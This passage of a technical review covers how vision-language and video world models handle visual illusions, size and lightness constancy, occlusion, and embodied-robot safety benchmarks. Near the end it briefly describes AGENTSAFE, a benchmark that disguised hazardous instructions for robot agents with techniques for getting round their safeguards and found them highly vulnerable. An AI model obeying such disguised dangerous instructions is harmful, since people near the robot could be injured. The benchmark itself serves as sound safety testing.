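In a separate test, the models saw only the inducers, such as fins with no lines between them, and had to answer the usual question with "yes" or "no". GPT-5 gave the memorised answer every time for both the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures. The Müller-Lyer result is weaker evidence against GPT-5, because two pairs of fins still mark out two equal distances, and people see the illusion from the fins alone. The Ebbinghaus question was whether two orange circles were the same size, but the picture contained no orange circles. No Claude or Qwen model gave the memorised answer to the Ebbinghaus question.

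### Why accuracy fell on the controls

The multiplier is harder to trust because the models did worse on the controls as the perturbation got stronger. GPT-5's accuracy fell from about 70% to 25%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from about 70% to 20%. The controls contain no famous figure to recall, and a larger difference between two bare lines should be easier to notice. Sun and colleagues also mark the strength at which people reliably detected the change, which implies that higher strengths were easier for people. They do not explain why the models got worse.

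The explanation may lie in what "strength" means, but the supplement lists the symbol only as "perturbation strength" and does not define it. In the team's data files, released as *VI Probe*, the strengths for the Müller-Lyer figure run from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 1.5, skipping 1.0. The number may be the length of one line relative to the other, because at 1.0 the lines would be equal. If so, the difference between the lines shrinks as the number rises to 0.9 and grows again from 1.1. Accuracy should then be lowest in the middle of the range, which would explain a decline over the first half but not a decline throughout. The published charts use another scale, which includes negative values. Measuring the lines in the released images would show what the levels correspond to.

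The answer affects the multiplier because its denominator depends on the controls. If GPT-5 had judged every perturbed control correctly, its drop of 44.31 points would have been a gain of 3.45, and its multiplier would have been about 25, even if its answers to the illusions stayed the same. Better vision can therefore make a model appear far more dependent on memory. The scores of 4% with inducers and 52% without are easier to compare because both come from the same range of strengths.

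### Telling models to ignore what they know

Sun and colleagues also added an instruction to set aside prior knowledge and judge only from what was visible in the image. They report the effect on size illusions, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Perturbed, before | Perturbed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 14 | 2 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78 | 59 | 23 | 51 |
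| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72 | 54 | 30 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 12 | 38 | 17 | 31 |

They conclude that the instruction switched GPT-5 from recalling answers to analysing the image. With the instruction, GPT-5 did do as well on perturbed illusions as on perturbed controls (66% against 65%), so it could detect the difference between the targets. But if it had been analysing the image, it should also have recognised equal targets when inducers were present. It scored 14% on those, although it got every equal control right with the same instruction. Its average over the original and perturbed images fell from 50% to 40%.

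There are at least two other explanations. GPT-5 may have replaced one default answer with another, since an instruction to ignore expectations suggests that the expected answer, "equal", is wrong. Or it may have taken "direct visual perception" to mean how the picture looks, in which case a person would answer "different". VI-Probe cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its basic question does not specify whether it is about how long the lines look or how long they are.

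Drawing guides such as grids and alignment marks on the images did not solve the problem either. The guides raised accuracy on the original size illusions for 13 of 15 models, by about 6 points on average over all 15, but lowered it on the perturbed images for 12, by about 7 points.

### Removing the inducers from the picture

The 2026 DataCV Challenge used questions like VI-Probe's and barred entrants from retraining their models. Zha and colleagues came second by altering the images to weaken or remove the inducers. For the Ebbinghaus figure, they kept only the orange discs, mirrored one half of the picture and laid it over the other, so that any difference in size would appear as a ring. For simultaneous contrast, they cut out the two patches and placed them side by side on plain grey.

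With these changes, tailored prompts and a majority vote over five answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.57% on the original images and 82.38% on the perturbed ones. Without any help, it scored 62.75% overall on a sample of 63 images. This was not far above the 50% a model would score by always giving the familiar answer, since the competition counted each question separately.

The altered images account for only part of the improvement. On the full test set, an early version with simple image changes scored 56.67%, and more elaborate changes raised this to 73.10%. New prompts and voting added another 17 points. The prompt for the Müller-Lyer figure included an instruction to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic". This rule is fitted to the competition and would give wrong answers for lines that differ slightly. The method also has to identify the type of illusion from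 the wording of the question before it can choose how to alter the image.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, entered the same competition with a different method. They let models from Google's Gemini Flash family draw lines on a copy of the image, crop regions and compare them. For figures in which straight lines look curved, the model usually drew a straight reference line in the right place. But it often still reported that the target line was straight when the target visibly curved away from the reference. Wang and Wang observed this in the model's records and give no count, but it fits the idea that some errors arise after the model has obtained the relevant information.

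Vision-language models may misjudge edited illusions because of their training data. Nearly every picture online that resembles an illusion is one, so a model rarely learns that the central discs in an Ebbinghaus figure can differ in size. If this explanation is right, adding edited figures with correct captions to the training data would help. The model might also memorise those figures, so a fair test would need illusions left out of that training.

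### The instruction ladder

Newer models have since faced a test that separates how a figure looks from what is true of it. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, used 25 illusions and made 300 new drawings of them, varying the colours, sizes and positions. Each illusion had three versions:

- normal, with the inducers in their usual arrangement;
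- reversed, with the inducers rearranged, which in 13 of the illusions makes the other target look larger, longer or lighter to people;
- control, with the inducers removed.

Some controls also contained a real difference of 10%, to check that the models could see one.

Watanabe asked about each image in eight ways, called rungs. At the neutral rung, the Müller-Lyer question was "Which line looks longer?" Another rung asked which line was "actually longer". The other six kept the question about appearance but added a warning not to be fooled, a statement that the figure was an illusion, the kind of illusion, its name, the true answer, or a false claim that the other line was slightly longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 460,800 one-word answers in total, with and without thinking, the setting that lets a model reason before it answers.

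| Result | Haiku, no thinking | Haiku, thinking | Sonnet, no thinking | Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers about appearance after hearing the truth | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct on real 10% differences, neutral question | 77% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Illusions with an effect caused by the image, after hearing the truth | 6 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

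Naming or explaining the illusion did not reduce the illusion answers. Among the questions about appearance, only the warning reduced them.

The last row of the table corrects for answers that have nothing to do with the inducers. A model that always answers "top" will match the illusion on only one of the two figures, normal or reversed, so among its answers that name a side, the share that name the illusion's side is 0.5. A share reliably above 0.5 means the answers follow the inducers. Sonnet with thinking scored 0.85 after being told the truth, and Haiku without thinking scored 0.55. Haiku gave the illusion answer 71% of the time, which would have looked like a strong effect without this check.

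For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a figure contains a triangle, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the controls from the share on the illusions. For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer to the controls almost every time. These were the Kanizsa figure, in which people see a triangle that isn't drawn, and four patterns known for apparent motion or a false spiral. In the Kanizsa control, the corner shapes faced outwards, so nothing suggested a triangle, but the models reported one in at least 90% of answers. Sonnet reported a triangle more often in the control than in the illusion.

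One of the five illusions, the rotating snakes, gave a mixed result. People see its still circles turn in a direction that depends on the order of light and dark patches. All the settings reported rotation in a control that does not appear to move. But in 99% of its answers to the neutral question about the real illusion, Sonnet with thinking named the direction that people would see, so it must have used the order of the patches. Haiku named the same direction regardless of the order of the patches.

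When the prompt falsely called one side larger, Sonnet usually named that side on controls. On illusion figures, most of its answers contradicted the prompt and followed the inducers, so the picture could outweigh a claim that Sonnet would otherwise tend to accept.

### What the two designs leave untested

VI-Probe and the instruction ladder include different figures, which may explain why their results can appear to contradict each other. GPT-5 failed on unequal lines in VI-Probe, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered nearly every question about physical facts correctly in the instruction ladder.

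| Figure | VI-Probe | Instruction ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Inducers, equal targets | Yes | Yes, with normal and reversed inducers |
| Inducers, unequal targets | Yes | No |
| No inducers, equal targets | Yes | Yes |
| No inducers, unequal targets | Yes, at ten strengths | Yes, for 11 illusions, with a 10% difference |

VI-Probe's models failed mainly in the second row. Watanabe put real differences only in figures without inducers, so the study does not retest real differences with inducers present. Sonnet was right that two Müller-Lyer lines with fins were physically the same, but a model reciting the caption would have been right too. Sonnet detected 10% differences in the controls, but this may not carry over to figures with inducers, because GPT-5 also detected some differences in the controls and almost none once inducers were present.

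The newer models may have overcome the problem. The closest evidence is from the competition, where Claude Opus 4.6 still did poorly without help in early 2026. VI-Probe's main figures cover models from 2025, and neither Sonnet 5.5 nor Haiku 5.5 was among them. Watanabe tested only one developer's models, so the results may not hold for other companies' models. Watanabe also collected no human answers, so some of the new drawings may affect people less than the classic versions do.

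A combined experiment would vary the real size difference between the targets, in figures with both normal and reversed inducers, and ask how the targets look and how they actually compare. A model that repeats memorized captions would answer that the targets are physically equal whatever their size. If the model compares the targets, its answers about physical size would match the real difference, and its answers about appearance would change as that difference grew.

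### Persistence after learning the truth

People can measure the Müller-Lyer lines, accept that they are equal and still see one as longer. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1999 that an early stage of vision is cognitively impenetrable, which means a person's beliefs and goals cannot change its output. Knowledge can still influence where people look and how they judge what they see, as in Taylor and Mitchell's experiment with slanted discs.

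Watanabe's models behaved similarly. Telling them the truth about a figure did not change their answers about how it looked, and they answered questions about the physical facts correctly. But Watanabe points out that the models may have learned how people describe these figures, and that the data cannot show whether this explains their answers.

A model could learn this pattern from texts about illusions, which describe it. A typical caption explains that the lines are equal and that one will still look longer after the reader has checked. A model that had absorbed such captions would answer "same" when asked about the lines' actual lengths and "top" when asked which looks longer, and being told that the lines are equal would give it no reason to change the second answer. Vision that is impenetrable to knowledge would produce the same answers, so the illusion's persistence is very weak evidence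 for either explanation.

Reversing the inducers rules out a fixed preference for one side and the recall of a single picture, but a model could still pass by recognising outward-pointing fins and applying the rule that a line with such fins looks longer. This model would also pass on new drawings without any distortion in how it represents length.

Some of Watanabe's results do suggest that the models relied on learned descriptions. The clearest evidence is that they gave illusion answers on control figures. In a check before the main run, the illusion and its typical answer also appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before they replied. Haiku's answers followed the inducers only when it could think first, with a score of 0.79 on the neutral question against 0.54 without thinking, whereas illusions in people do not depend on reasoning. However, Haiku also missed more real differences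 without thinking, so thinking may have helped it use the image.

With thinking off, Sonnet's answers followed the inducers in 13 illusions, which is some evidence on the other side. But it failed on the Ponzo figure, which is directly linked to size constancy. Its score there, also with thinking off, was 0.50 both before and after it was told the truth. Random choices would give that score, but so would always naming the top bar, which is the textbook answer for the usual drawing but wrong when the lines converge towards the bottom.

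The strength of an illusion would be a better test than its direction, because captions identify which line looks longer but seldom include how much longer it looks or how the effect changes with the drawing. Dewar found that the length and angle of the Müller-Lyer fins both affect the strength of the illusion in people, and Watanabe's drawing program can vary both. Researchers could lengthen one line step by step until a model picked each line as the longer one equally often, repeat this for many fin lengths and angles, and have people judge the same drawings. A model that had only learned the captions would be unlikely to match how the illusion's strength varies in people.

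## Constancy and illusions in models that predict video

Researchers test video world models by measuring the objects in the frames they generate, because the models do not answer questions. The results matter for models in practical use, such as the one described in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), whose generated scenes help train and test the software that controls cars and robots. If a pedestrian in such a scene grows while walking away, the software trains on false information about distance.

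### Illusory motion in a network that predicts frames

Claude Sonnet 5.5 could name which way the still rings in the rotating snakes illusion seem to turn, but it may have learned this from captions. A network trained only on video has no captions to learn from.

Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues tested a video-predicting network called PredNet in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (2018). Its design follows predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and passes on only the errors. They trained PredNet to predict the next frame using about 530,000 frames of video from cameras that theme park visitors wore on their caps. Then they showed it the same still picture of the Rotating Snakes illusion 20 times in a row and had it generate the next frames. The correct prediction would be the same picture again.

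They measured movement between the generated frames with optical flow, which estimates how far each part of a picture has shifted from one frame to the next. The rings turned in the directions that people see. In a picture with four rings, the average shift was 0.081 pixels, compared with 0.013 pixels in a control that looks still to people. The illusion appeared after about 400,000 training frames, roughly ten times as many as PredNet needed to predict the rotation of a real propeller. In a follow-up, *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) tested such networks on 1,500 images and found that the networks clearly separated motion illusions from ordinary photographs and paintings.

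In *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) reproduced the main result with the trained network that Watanabe's group had shared. They then trained ten more PredNets on the same videos, with different random starting weights.

| Still picture | What people see | What the ten new networks predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured rotating snakes | Counter-clockwise rotation | 4 counter-clockwise, 1 clockwise, 5 weak or no rotation |
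| Greyscale rotating snakes | Counter-clockwise rotation | No rotation |
| Symmetrical control | No rotation | No rotation |
| Colour-gradient rings (Fraser-Wilcox) | Clockwise rotation | 4 clockwise, 4 counter-clockwise |

Of the five networks that predicted rotation in the coloured snakes, four predicted it in the direction people see. If both directions were equally likely, at least four of the five would match people about 19% of the time by chance, so ten networks are too few to establish a preference for the human direction.

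People also vary in what they see, so variation alone does not make the networks unlike them. In a 1979 experiment on a related figure, 41% of participants saw no motion, motion in the opposite direction, or motion that kept changing direction. The greyscale result is stronger evidence of a difference, because people do see the illusion in the greyscale figure. Unfamiliarity with greyscale pictures does not explain the networks' failure, since ten further networks trained on greyscale video also predicted no rotation.

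Watanabe and colleagues took the illusion as support for predictive coding. But Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, produced it with a model that neither learns nor predicts. The model adds up the responses of simple motion detectors, each of which levels off when its input is strong. It also reproduces the weak reverse rotation that people see at certain shades of grey. Since such a simple mechanism can produce the illusion, a PredNet that matched people perfectly would still be only weak evidence that human vision works by prediction.

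### Motion estimators with simulated eye movements

People see the snakes turn mostly after a blink or a small eye movement, but PredNet was tested on 20 identical frames, which included neither. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) simulated these events for ten models that estimate the motion in a video but do not generate frames. The figure stayed still, appeared suddenly on a blank screen, or jumped diagonally by 15 to 120 pixels in each direction. It came in greyscale, blue-yellow and red-green versions, each with a control that had the same segments in a different order.

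Each model outputs an arrow for every point in the picture, giving the direction and speed of motion there. Rosario and colleagues compared these arrows with those of a disc that really rotates:

ρ = Σ (pᵢ · rᵢ) / (‖P‖ × ‖R‖)

Here pᵢ is the model's arrow at point i, rᵢ is the arrow for real rotation, and ‖P‖ and ‖R‖ are the overall sizes of the two sets of arrows. The score is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for rotation in the opposite direction. A model that detects only the jump scores about 0, because a uniform shift agrees with the rotation on one side of the disc and opposes it on the other.

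Nine of the models detected real rotation, but most scored near 0 on the illusion. The exception was Dual, a model based on research into human vision. It has one pathway for moving patterns of brightness and another for motion that brightness alone does not reveal. With small jumps, Dual scored above 0 on the greyscale and blue-yellow figures and close to 0 on their controls. On the red-green figure, it often scored below 0.

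These results depended on how the researchers simulated the eye movements. When they ran 1,000 sequences per colour version with jumps of random size, timing and direction, the greyscale scores fell significantly below 0 and the red-green scores rose above it. Only the blue-yellow result kept its sign. Dual is therefore closer to people than the other models on only one of the three colour versions.

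Two of the other models still matched people less well after being retrained on Dual's training data, and Dual got worse when the researchers removed either pathway. Dual's design therefore contributes to the effect. For engineering purposes, though, a motion estimator should find no rotation in a still picture. The snakes also have no clear connection with size, shape or lightness, so testing a model on them reveals little about whether it represents stable objects.

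### Objects that pass out of sight

Occlusion, when one object hides another, tests more directly whether a model keeps objects stable, because the hidden object disappears completely from the image and the model has to bring it back unchanged. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WROP, an occlusion benchmark that tests object permanence, which means that hidden things continue to exist, and solidity, which means that solid things cannot pass through each other.

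WROP consists of 150 programs that generate animated scenes, 90 for permanence and 60 for solidity. Each program varies details such as colour, material and lighting but keeps the problem the same. The clips last five seconds. A model receives the first half and a written description, and has to produce the second half, in which the important event happens. The test has 300 questions, two from each program.

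The researchers tested fourteen models. Twenty people compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had made them, and chose the better one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A model rated d points above another is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first at 1,724. PWM-WROP, which the researchers had trained on 1.5 million clips from the same 150 programs, came third at 1,680. The next best model that directly continues a clip, Grok Imagine, was rated 1,457, so raters should prefer PWM-WROP to it about 78% of the time.

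The winner of a comparison may still have made mistakes, so the ratings do not measure how often any model gets permanence right. Raters made only 50 to 52 comparisons per model, too few to cover most of its 300 answers. They judged naturalness and agreement with the description as well as permanence. Seven of the models edit the input clip frame by frame, so they cannot properly show events that come after it ends, and their low ratings may reflect that limitation. PWM-WROP's rating shows that training helps with familiar kinds of scenes, but not whether the skill transfers to other kinds.

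The individual failures are more informative. In one scene, three coloured balls roll into parallel tunnels, and Gemini Omni Flash generated four balls coming out. In another, a turntable carries a cup from the front to the back with a ball hidden under it. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly, but then lifted the cup that was now at the front and showed the ball under it. In a scene with barriers, the most common failure was to let a ball pass through a hole half its diameter. Several models did this, including the two winners.

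The raters' instructions said that objects should not change in colour, shape or count after being hidden, but did not mention size. Raters might therefore not have marked a model down for a ball that came out of a tunnel 10% larger than it went in.

Other benchmarks point to the same weakness in memory. *MemoBench* (2026) tested ten models on 360 clips in which objects leave the view and return, and none reliably preserved the objects. *MBench* (2026) scores an object's geometry and texture separately after the camera turns away and comes back.

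### Who should judge the clips

Zhang and colleagues used human raters partly because they consider VLMs unreliable judges of physical events. One reason they give, citing the ConstancyBench study, is that VLMs "lack reliable perceptual constancy". If a VLM mistakes a change in distance for a change in size, it will penalise correct clips and pass faulty ones.

The best model in that study scored 0.91, but a score on questions about bridges does not show that a VLM would detect an object gradually growing in a video. GPT-5's failure to detect real differences in VI-Probe's illusion figures is another reason for caution. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, nevertheless uses a VLM from the Qwen3-VL family to score whether objects change size properly with distance and whether lighting is consistent. Before relying on such scores, researchers could test the VLM on clips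 with known size errors to find the smallest error it detects.

### Measuring size in pixels

Researchers can also measure size without a judge. Rearranging the familiar-size formula from the MonoDepth experiment gives an object's image height as h = f × H / Z, where f is the focal length, H the real height and Z the distance. For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 0.2 metres tall has an image 100 pixels tall at 2 metres and 50 pixels tall at 4 metres. If the generated image is 60 pixels tall at 4 metres, the object has grown to 0.24 metres. Any ratio other than two to one between the image heights at these distances means that the object has changed size.

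Wu, Pi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency*, turned this relation into a benchmark called PDI-Bench. For a rigid object, h × Z should stay constant throughout a clip. One program outlines the object in each frame to get h, and another reconstructs the scene in three dimensions to get Z. The error in a frame is

ε = |ln(h × Z) − b|

where b is the median of ln(h × Z) over the first five frames. In the illustration, the product rises from 200 to 240, so the error is ln 1.2, or 0.18. The logarithm makes doubling and halving count equally.

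The researchers tested six video generators on 28 prompts and compared them with 15 real clips. The table converts their average size errors into factors, where 1.00 means no change and 2.00 means the size doubled or halved.

| Source of clips | All clips | Object moving towards or away from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Real video | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| CogVideoX-3 | 1.37 | 1.08 |
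| Veo 3.1 | 2.12 | 1.54 |
| Wan 2.2 | 2.54 | 1.39 |
| Sora | 5.34 | 1.30 |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.34 | 1.06 |

The second column is closest to a size-constancy experiment. In that column, HunyuanVideo's objects changed by a factor of about 1.06, not far from real video, while Veo 3.1's changed by about 1.54. HunyuanVideo was still worst overall because it made very large errors in a few clips.

Some of those errors are implausibly large. Sora's average error for objects on curved paths was 4.87, which corresponds to a factor of 130. A car that grew to 130 times its size would fill the screen, so in at least some clips the outline or the reconstruction probably failed. Wu and colleagues checked the programs' output before scoring and attribute the errors to the generators, but they acknowledge that their tools can fail on poor video.

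Seven computer-vision experts rated clips for physical realism, and their ratings put the generators in the same order as the benchmark did. This supports the conclusion that Sora and HunyuanVideo made visible mistakes. The exact match is partly luck, because some scores were almost tied. On a scale from 1 to 10, the experts gave Seedance 2.0 an average of 2.96 and CogVideoX-3 an average of 2.97.

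The test is also partly circular, because the reconstruction program has to estimate distance from the generated video itself. If it uses an object's image size as a cue to distance, it may treat a shrinking object as one that is moving away, and the test will miss the error. For example, *PhysQ2QBench* (2026) corrects its measurements for movement in depth, because such movement can make a true ratio of 4 look like 3.67. It uses the apparent width of a ball to guide the correction. This is sensible for measuring how far the ball has moved, but it would hide a change in the ball's size.

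One solution is to get the distance from the point where the object touches the floor, the cue that MonoDepth relied on. If a camera is half a metre above a level floor, that point should be 250 pixels below the horizon at 2 metres and 125 pixels below it at 4 metres. The object's height is the camera's height multiplied by h / y, where y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the contact point, and the focal length cancels out. In the illustration, this gives 0.5 × 100 / 250 = 0.2 metres and 0.5 × 60 / 125 = 0.24 metres. The method works only if the generated floor is flat and the horizon is clear, which a researcher can check with tiles or other regular markings.

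### Shape, light and three-dimensional consistency

PDI-Bench also measures shape, by tracking points on an object and checking whether the distances between them stay in proportion. An object that doubled in size evenly would still get a perfect shape score. Real clips had an average shape error of 0.12, while the generators' errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.52.

Work on three-dimensional consistency tests more broadly whether all the frames of a video could come from one stable scene. *Measuring 3D Spatial Geometric Consistency in Dynamic Video Generation* (2026) gives the example of distant mountains that narrow as a skier moves forward. *GeCo* (2025) combines optical flow with estimated depth to locate such distortions, and applies the measure to 2,560 clips from six generators. In clips prompted to show a camera circling a stationary globe, the globe often turned as well. *Orbia* (2026)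 compares depth and appearance when the camera returns to a place it has already shown. *WorldLens* (2025) scores whether cars and pedestrians in driving scenes keep their shape, colour and texture as they move. Problems such as a distorted background or unwanted movement can also lower these scores, so the measures do not isolate size or shape constancy.

*WMEval* (2026) tests lighting by inferring the sun's direction from each object's shadow. The directions inferred within a scene should agree, but they differed by 60 degrees in LingBot-World, 66 in Project Genie and 98 in Waypoint-1.5. Random compass directions differ by 90 degrees on average. Waypoint-1.5 still had the smoothest and most stable shadows, so a shadow can look convincing frame by frame and be inconsistent with the rest of the scene.

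Lightness constancy concerns the surface, so consistent shadows alone do not demonstrate it. A direct test would follow a grey card as it moves from light into shade. If the card's reflectance is 0.40 and the illuminance drops from 300 to 100 lux, its luminance should fall to a third. If it falls only to half, the card in the generated clip has become lighter, with a reflectance of 0.60. After converting pixel values to luminance, the researcher could estimate the change in illuminance from a uniform floor beside the card.

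Direct measurement of constancy in generated video is at an early stage. PDI-Bench covers size and shape in a few dozen clips per model, and the lighting measures do not measure surface reflectance.

### What video models represent internally

Generated clips show a model's errors but not what information the model had. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the encoders in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two models that learn by filling in missing parts of videos. The encoders convert video into internal activity but do not generate frames.

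Researchers showed video encoders pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible. In the impossible clip, an object might vanish, reverse its path or turn from a cube into a cone. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to tell the two clips apart. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose from the chance level of about 50% to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the layers. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output.

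One of the three kinds of impossible event is labelled shape constancy, but a cube that becomes a cone has actually changed shape. A system could detect that change without recognising that a slanted disc is round. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, so its success shows that the information is available, but not that the encoder uses it when predicting.

In a second experiment, Joseph and colleagues used clips of a single moving ball. They could read the ball's speed from the models' earliest layers, but its direction only from a third of the way through. They measured speed in pixels per frame. A slow ball nearby can have the same pixel speed as a fast ball far away, so the experiment does not test whether the models represent speed in the scene.

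The researchers also tested whether the models contain something like a physics engine, software that tracks a few quantities, such as position and velocity, and reuses them for every calculation. If so, the activity that encodes direction should also help to identify impossible events. But the activity that encodes direction and the activity that identifies impossible events overlapped by only 7% to 13%, about what random patterns would give. Changing the encoded direction required adjusting dozens of components together, which reduced the error to less than half a degree, compared with more than 80 degrees when only one was adjusted.

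Both abilities did depend on the same processing step. When the researchers blocked connections between nearby moments in the layers where the abilities emerge, accuracy on impossible events dropped from 78% to 52%, while accuracy at classifying still photographs dropped only from 34% to 30%. These results suggest that the encoders have no single, reusable store of physical quantities. Such a model could still achieve good constancy through many specialised mechanisms, but it might keep an object's size stable in one kind of scene and not in another.

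The same doubt applies to generators, which Joseph and colleagues did not examine. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test generators without judging their clips. Many generators learn by removing noise from videos, and they tend to make larger errors on videos that are improbable given their training. Xie and colleagues added the same noise to 1,232 real videos and to reversed copies, then counted how often a model's error was larger on the reversed copy. For some of the 13 models, this happened reliably more than half the time, but people were much better at telling which way a video was running.

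Researchers could adapt this method to size constancy with two rendered clips in which a ball's image grows by the same amount, in one because the ball rolls towards the camera and in the other because it swells in place. A model that relates size to distance should make larger prediction errors on the second clip. The error also depends on details such as texture and the amount of movement, so the test would need many pairs, including some in which a stationary balloon grows because someone is inflating it.

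## What constancy tests add to safety evaluation of embodied agents

A constancy error becomes dangerous when a machine acts on it. If a car's software misjudges the size of a pedestrian, it may also misjudge the distance to them and brake too late.

### A child mistaken for an adult

In a hypothetical example, a car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a child 1.1 metres tall is standing in the road 20 metres ahead. The child's image is 1,000 × 1.1 / 20 = 55 pixels tall. If the software mistakes the child for an adult 1.7 metres tall and calculates the distance from that height, it gets 1,000 × 1.7 / 55, or about 30.9 metres.

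At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car travels 13.9 metres during one second of reaction time. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres, so the car needs 27.7 metres to stop. By the software's estimate, it has about 3 metres to spare, but it has already passed the last point at which it could stop in time.

If the software reacts at an estimated 27.7 metres, the child is actually 17.9 metres away, and the car hits the child at about 42 km/h. With a correct estimate, the car would have stopped just short. Reacting at an estimated 42.8 metres would compensate for the error, but the car would then stop 15 metres short of every adult whose height the software judged correctly.

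Real systems often have information besides apparent size. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the child's feet appear 75 pixels below the horizon, while an adult's feet at 30.9 metres would appear only 49 pixels below it. A network that relies on this vertical position, as MonoDepth did, would place the child correctly but make errors when the camera tilts. Radar and lidar measure distance without assuming an object's size.

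The car's own movement also provides a check on the assumed height. In a tenth of a second, the car moves 1.4 metres closer and the child's image grows from 55 to 59 pixels. The software's distance estimate falls from 30.9 to 28.8 metres, which implies a closing speed of 77 km/h. Since the car is travelling at 50 km/h, either the person is running towards it at 27 km/h or the assumed height is wrong.

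### What embodied safety benchmarks measure

TranSpread's *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real* (2026), which summarizes a review of VLMs in robots, describes how an agent's errors can pass from perception into planning and then into movement. Different benchmarks score different parts of this chain.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues) tested 16 VLMs as planners for a simulated household robot. Its 161 scenarios contain 388 hazards, many of which appear only once the robot starts work, such as a stain on a plate that was inside a cupboard. Each hazard has a safety condition and an action that triggers a check. For example, the plate must be clean before the robot puts an apple on it, and the stove must be off after cooking. Checking during the task catches a robot that puts the apple on the dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards, which an inspection of the final scene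 would miss.

GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of safe completion, 42.5%. The models were much worse at taking precautions before a risky action than at tidying up afterwards. GPT-4o met 17% of the conditions that applied before the action and 82% of those that applied after it. When the prompt listed the conditions, GPT-4o met 91% of them overall. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

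Lu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is perceiving and noticing risks. But the listed conditions specified both what to look for and that it mattered, so the improvement doesn't show whether a model had missed the stain or had seen it and ignored it. Drawing boxes around the objects raised the share of hazards that models named before planning by an average of 13.5 points, which is some evidence that perception was part of the problem.

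Errors in estimating an object's size would rarely affect these scores, because the agent chooses from 18 ready-made skills, such as opening a cupboard or placing one thing on another, and the simulator carries out the movement. An agent that estimated a mug at twice its real size could still pick it up. Distance matters for a few hazards, such as a power strip beside a mug of tea, but the check only records whether the two are next to each other.

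*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying et al., 2025) tested whether agents obey dangerous instructions, such as "set fire to the curtains". It disguised each of 1,350 hazardous tasks with six techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, for a total of 8,100 instructions, and found the agents highly vulnerable. The benchmark scores perception separately, as the share of the objects in a scene that the agent lists, so misjudging their sizes or positions doesn't lower the score.

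*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind PDI-Bench) comes closest to testing constancy. It treats an image as the product of four factors (material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry) and divides these into 16 kinds of "physical visual stress", such as transparent objects, mirror-like reflections, extreme camera angles, darkness, and objects in a pile. Its images, used in about 7,200 items, include some from existing datasets, new photographs, and ordinary images edited to add stress.

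The questions resemble those a robot's planner has to answer. Some are multiple-choice questions about where things are, what state they are in, or what to do next. Others require the model to mark a target object or a free space with a point or a box.

Part of the benchmark uses the same questions about the same scenes before and after editing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by model family.

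| Model family | Ordinary image | Stressed image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0 | 35.5 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The two lowest-scoring model families lost almost no accuracy, but only because they were already getting about nine in ten questions wrong. A small drop is evidence of robustness only if the model did well to begin with.

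Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored highest of the 16 models on the full benchmark, at 58.1%, compared with 46.2% for GPT-5.5 and 44.8% for Gemini 3.1. Objects in a pile were the hardest category, with no model above 28.3%. Geometric stress reduced accuracy most on questions about location, while poor lighting affected some models' judgements of an object's state.

Two choices in the scoring probably lowered these numbers. Each model could output at most 64 tokens (word fragments), which leaves little room for step-by-step reasoning and may have held back GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 in particular. Wu and colleagues also required each predicted box to overlap the correct one by 95%. A box 100 pixels square that is 3 pixels too far to the left overlaps by only 94% and fails, although a robot's gripper might tolerate that error. The same rules apply to ordinary and stressed images, so the comparison between them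 is less sensitive to these choices.

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a VLM identifies the kind of stress, an image editor tries to undo it, and the VLM then answers using both the original and the edited image. For a dark scene, the editor might brighten the image to correct explicitly for the lighting. The VLM still sees the original because the editor can also change details that matter. This method raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 43.2% to 49.0%.

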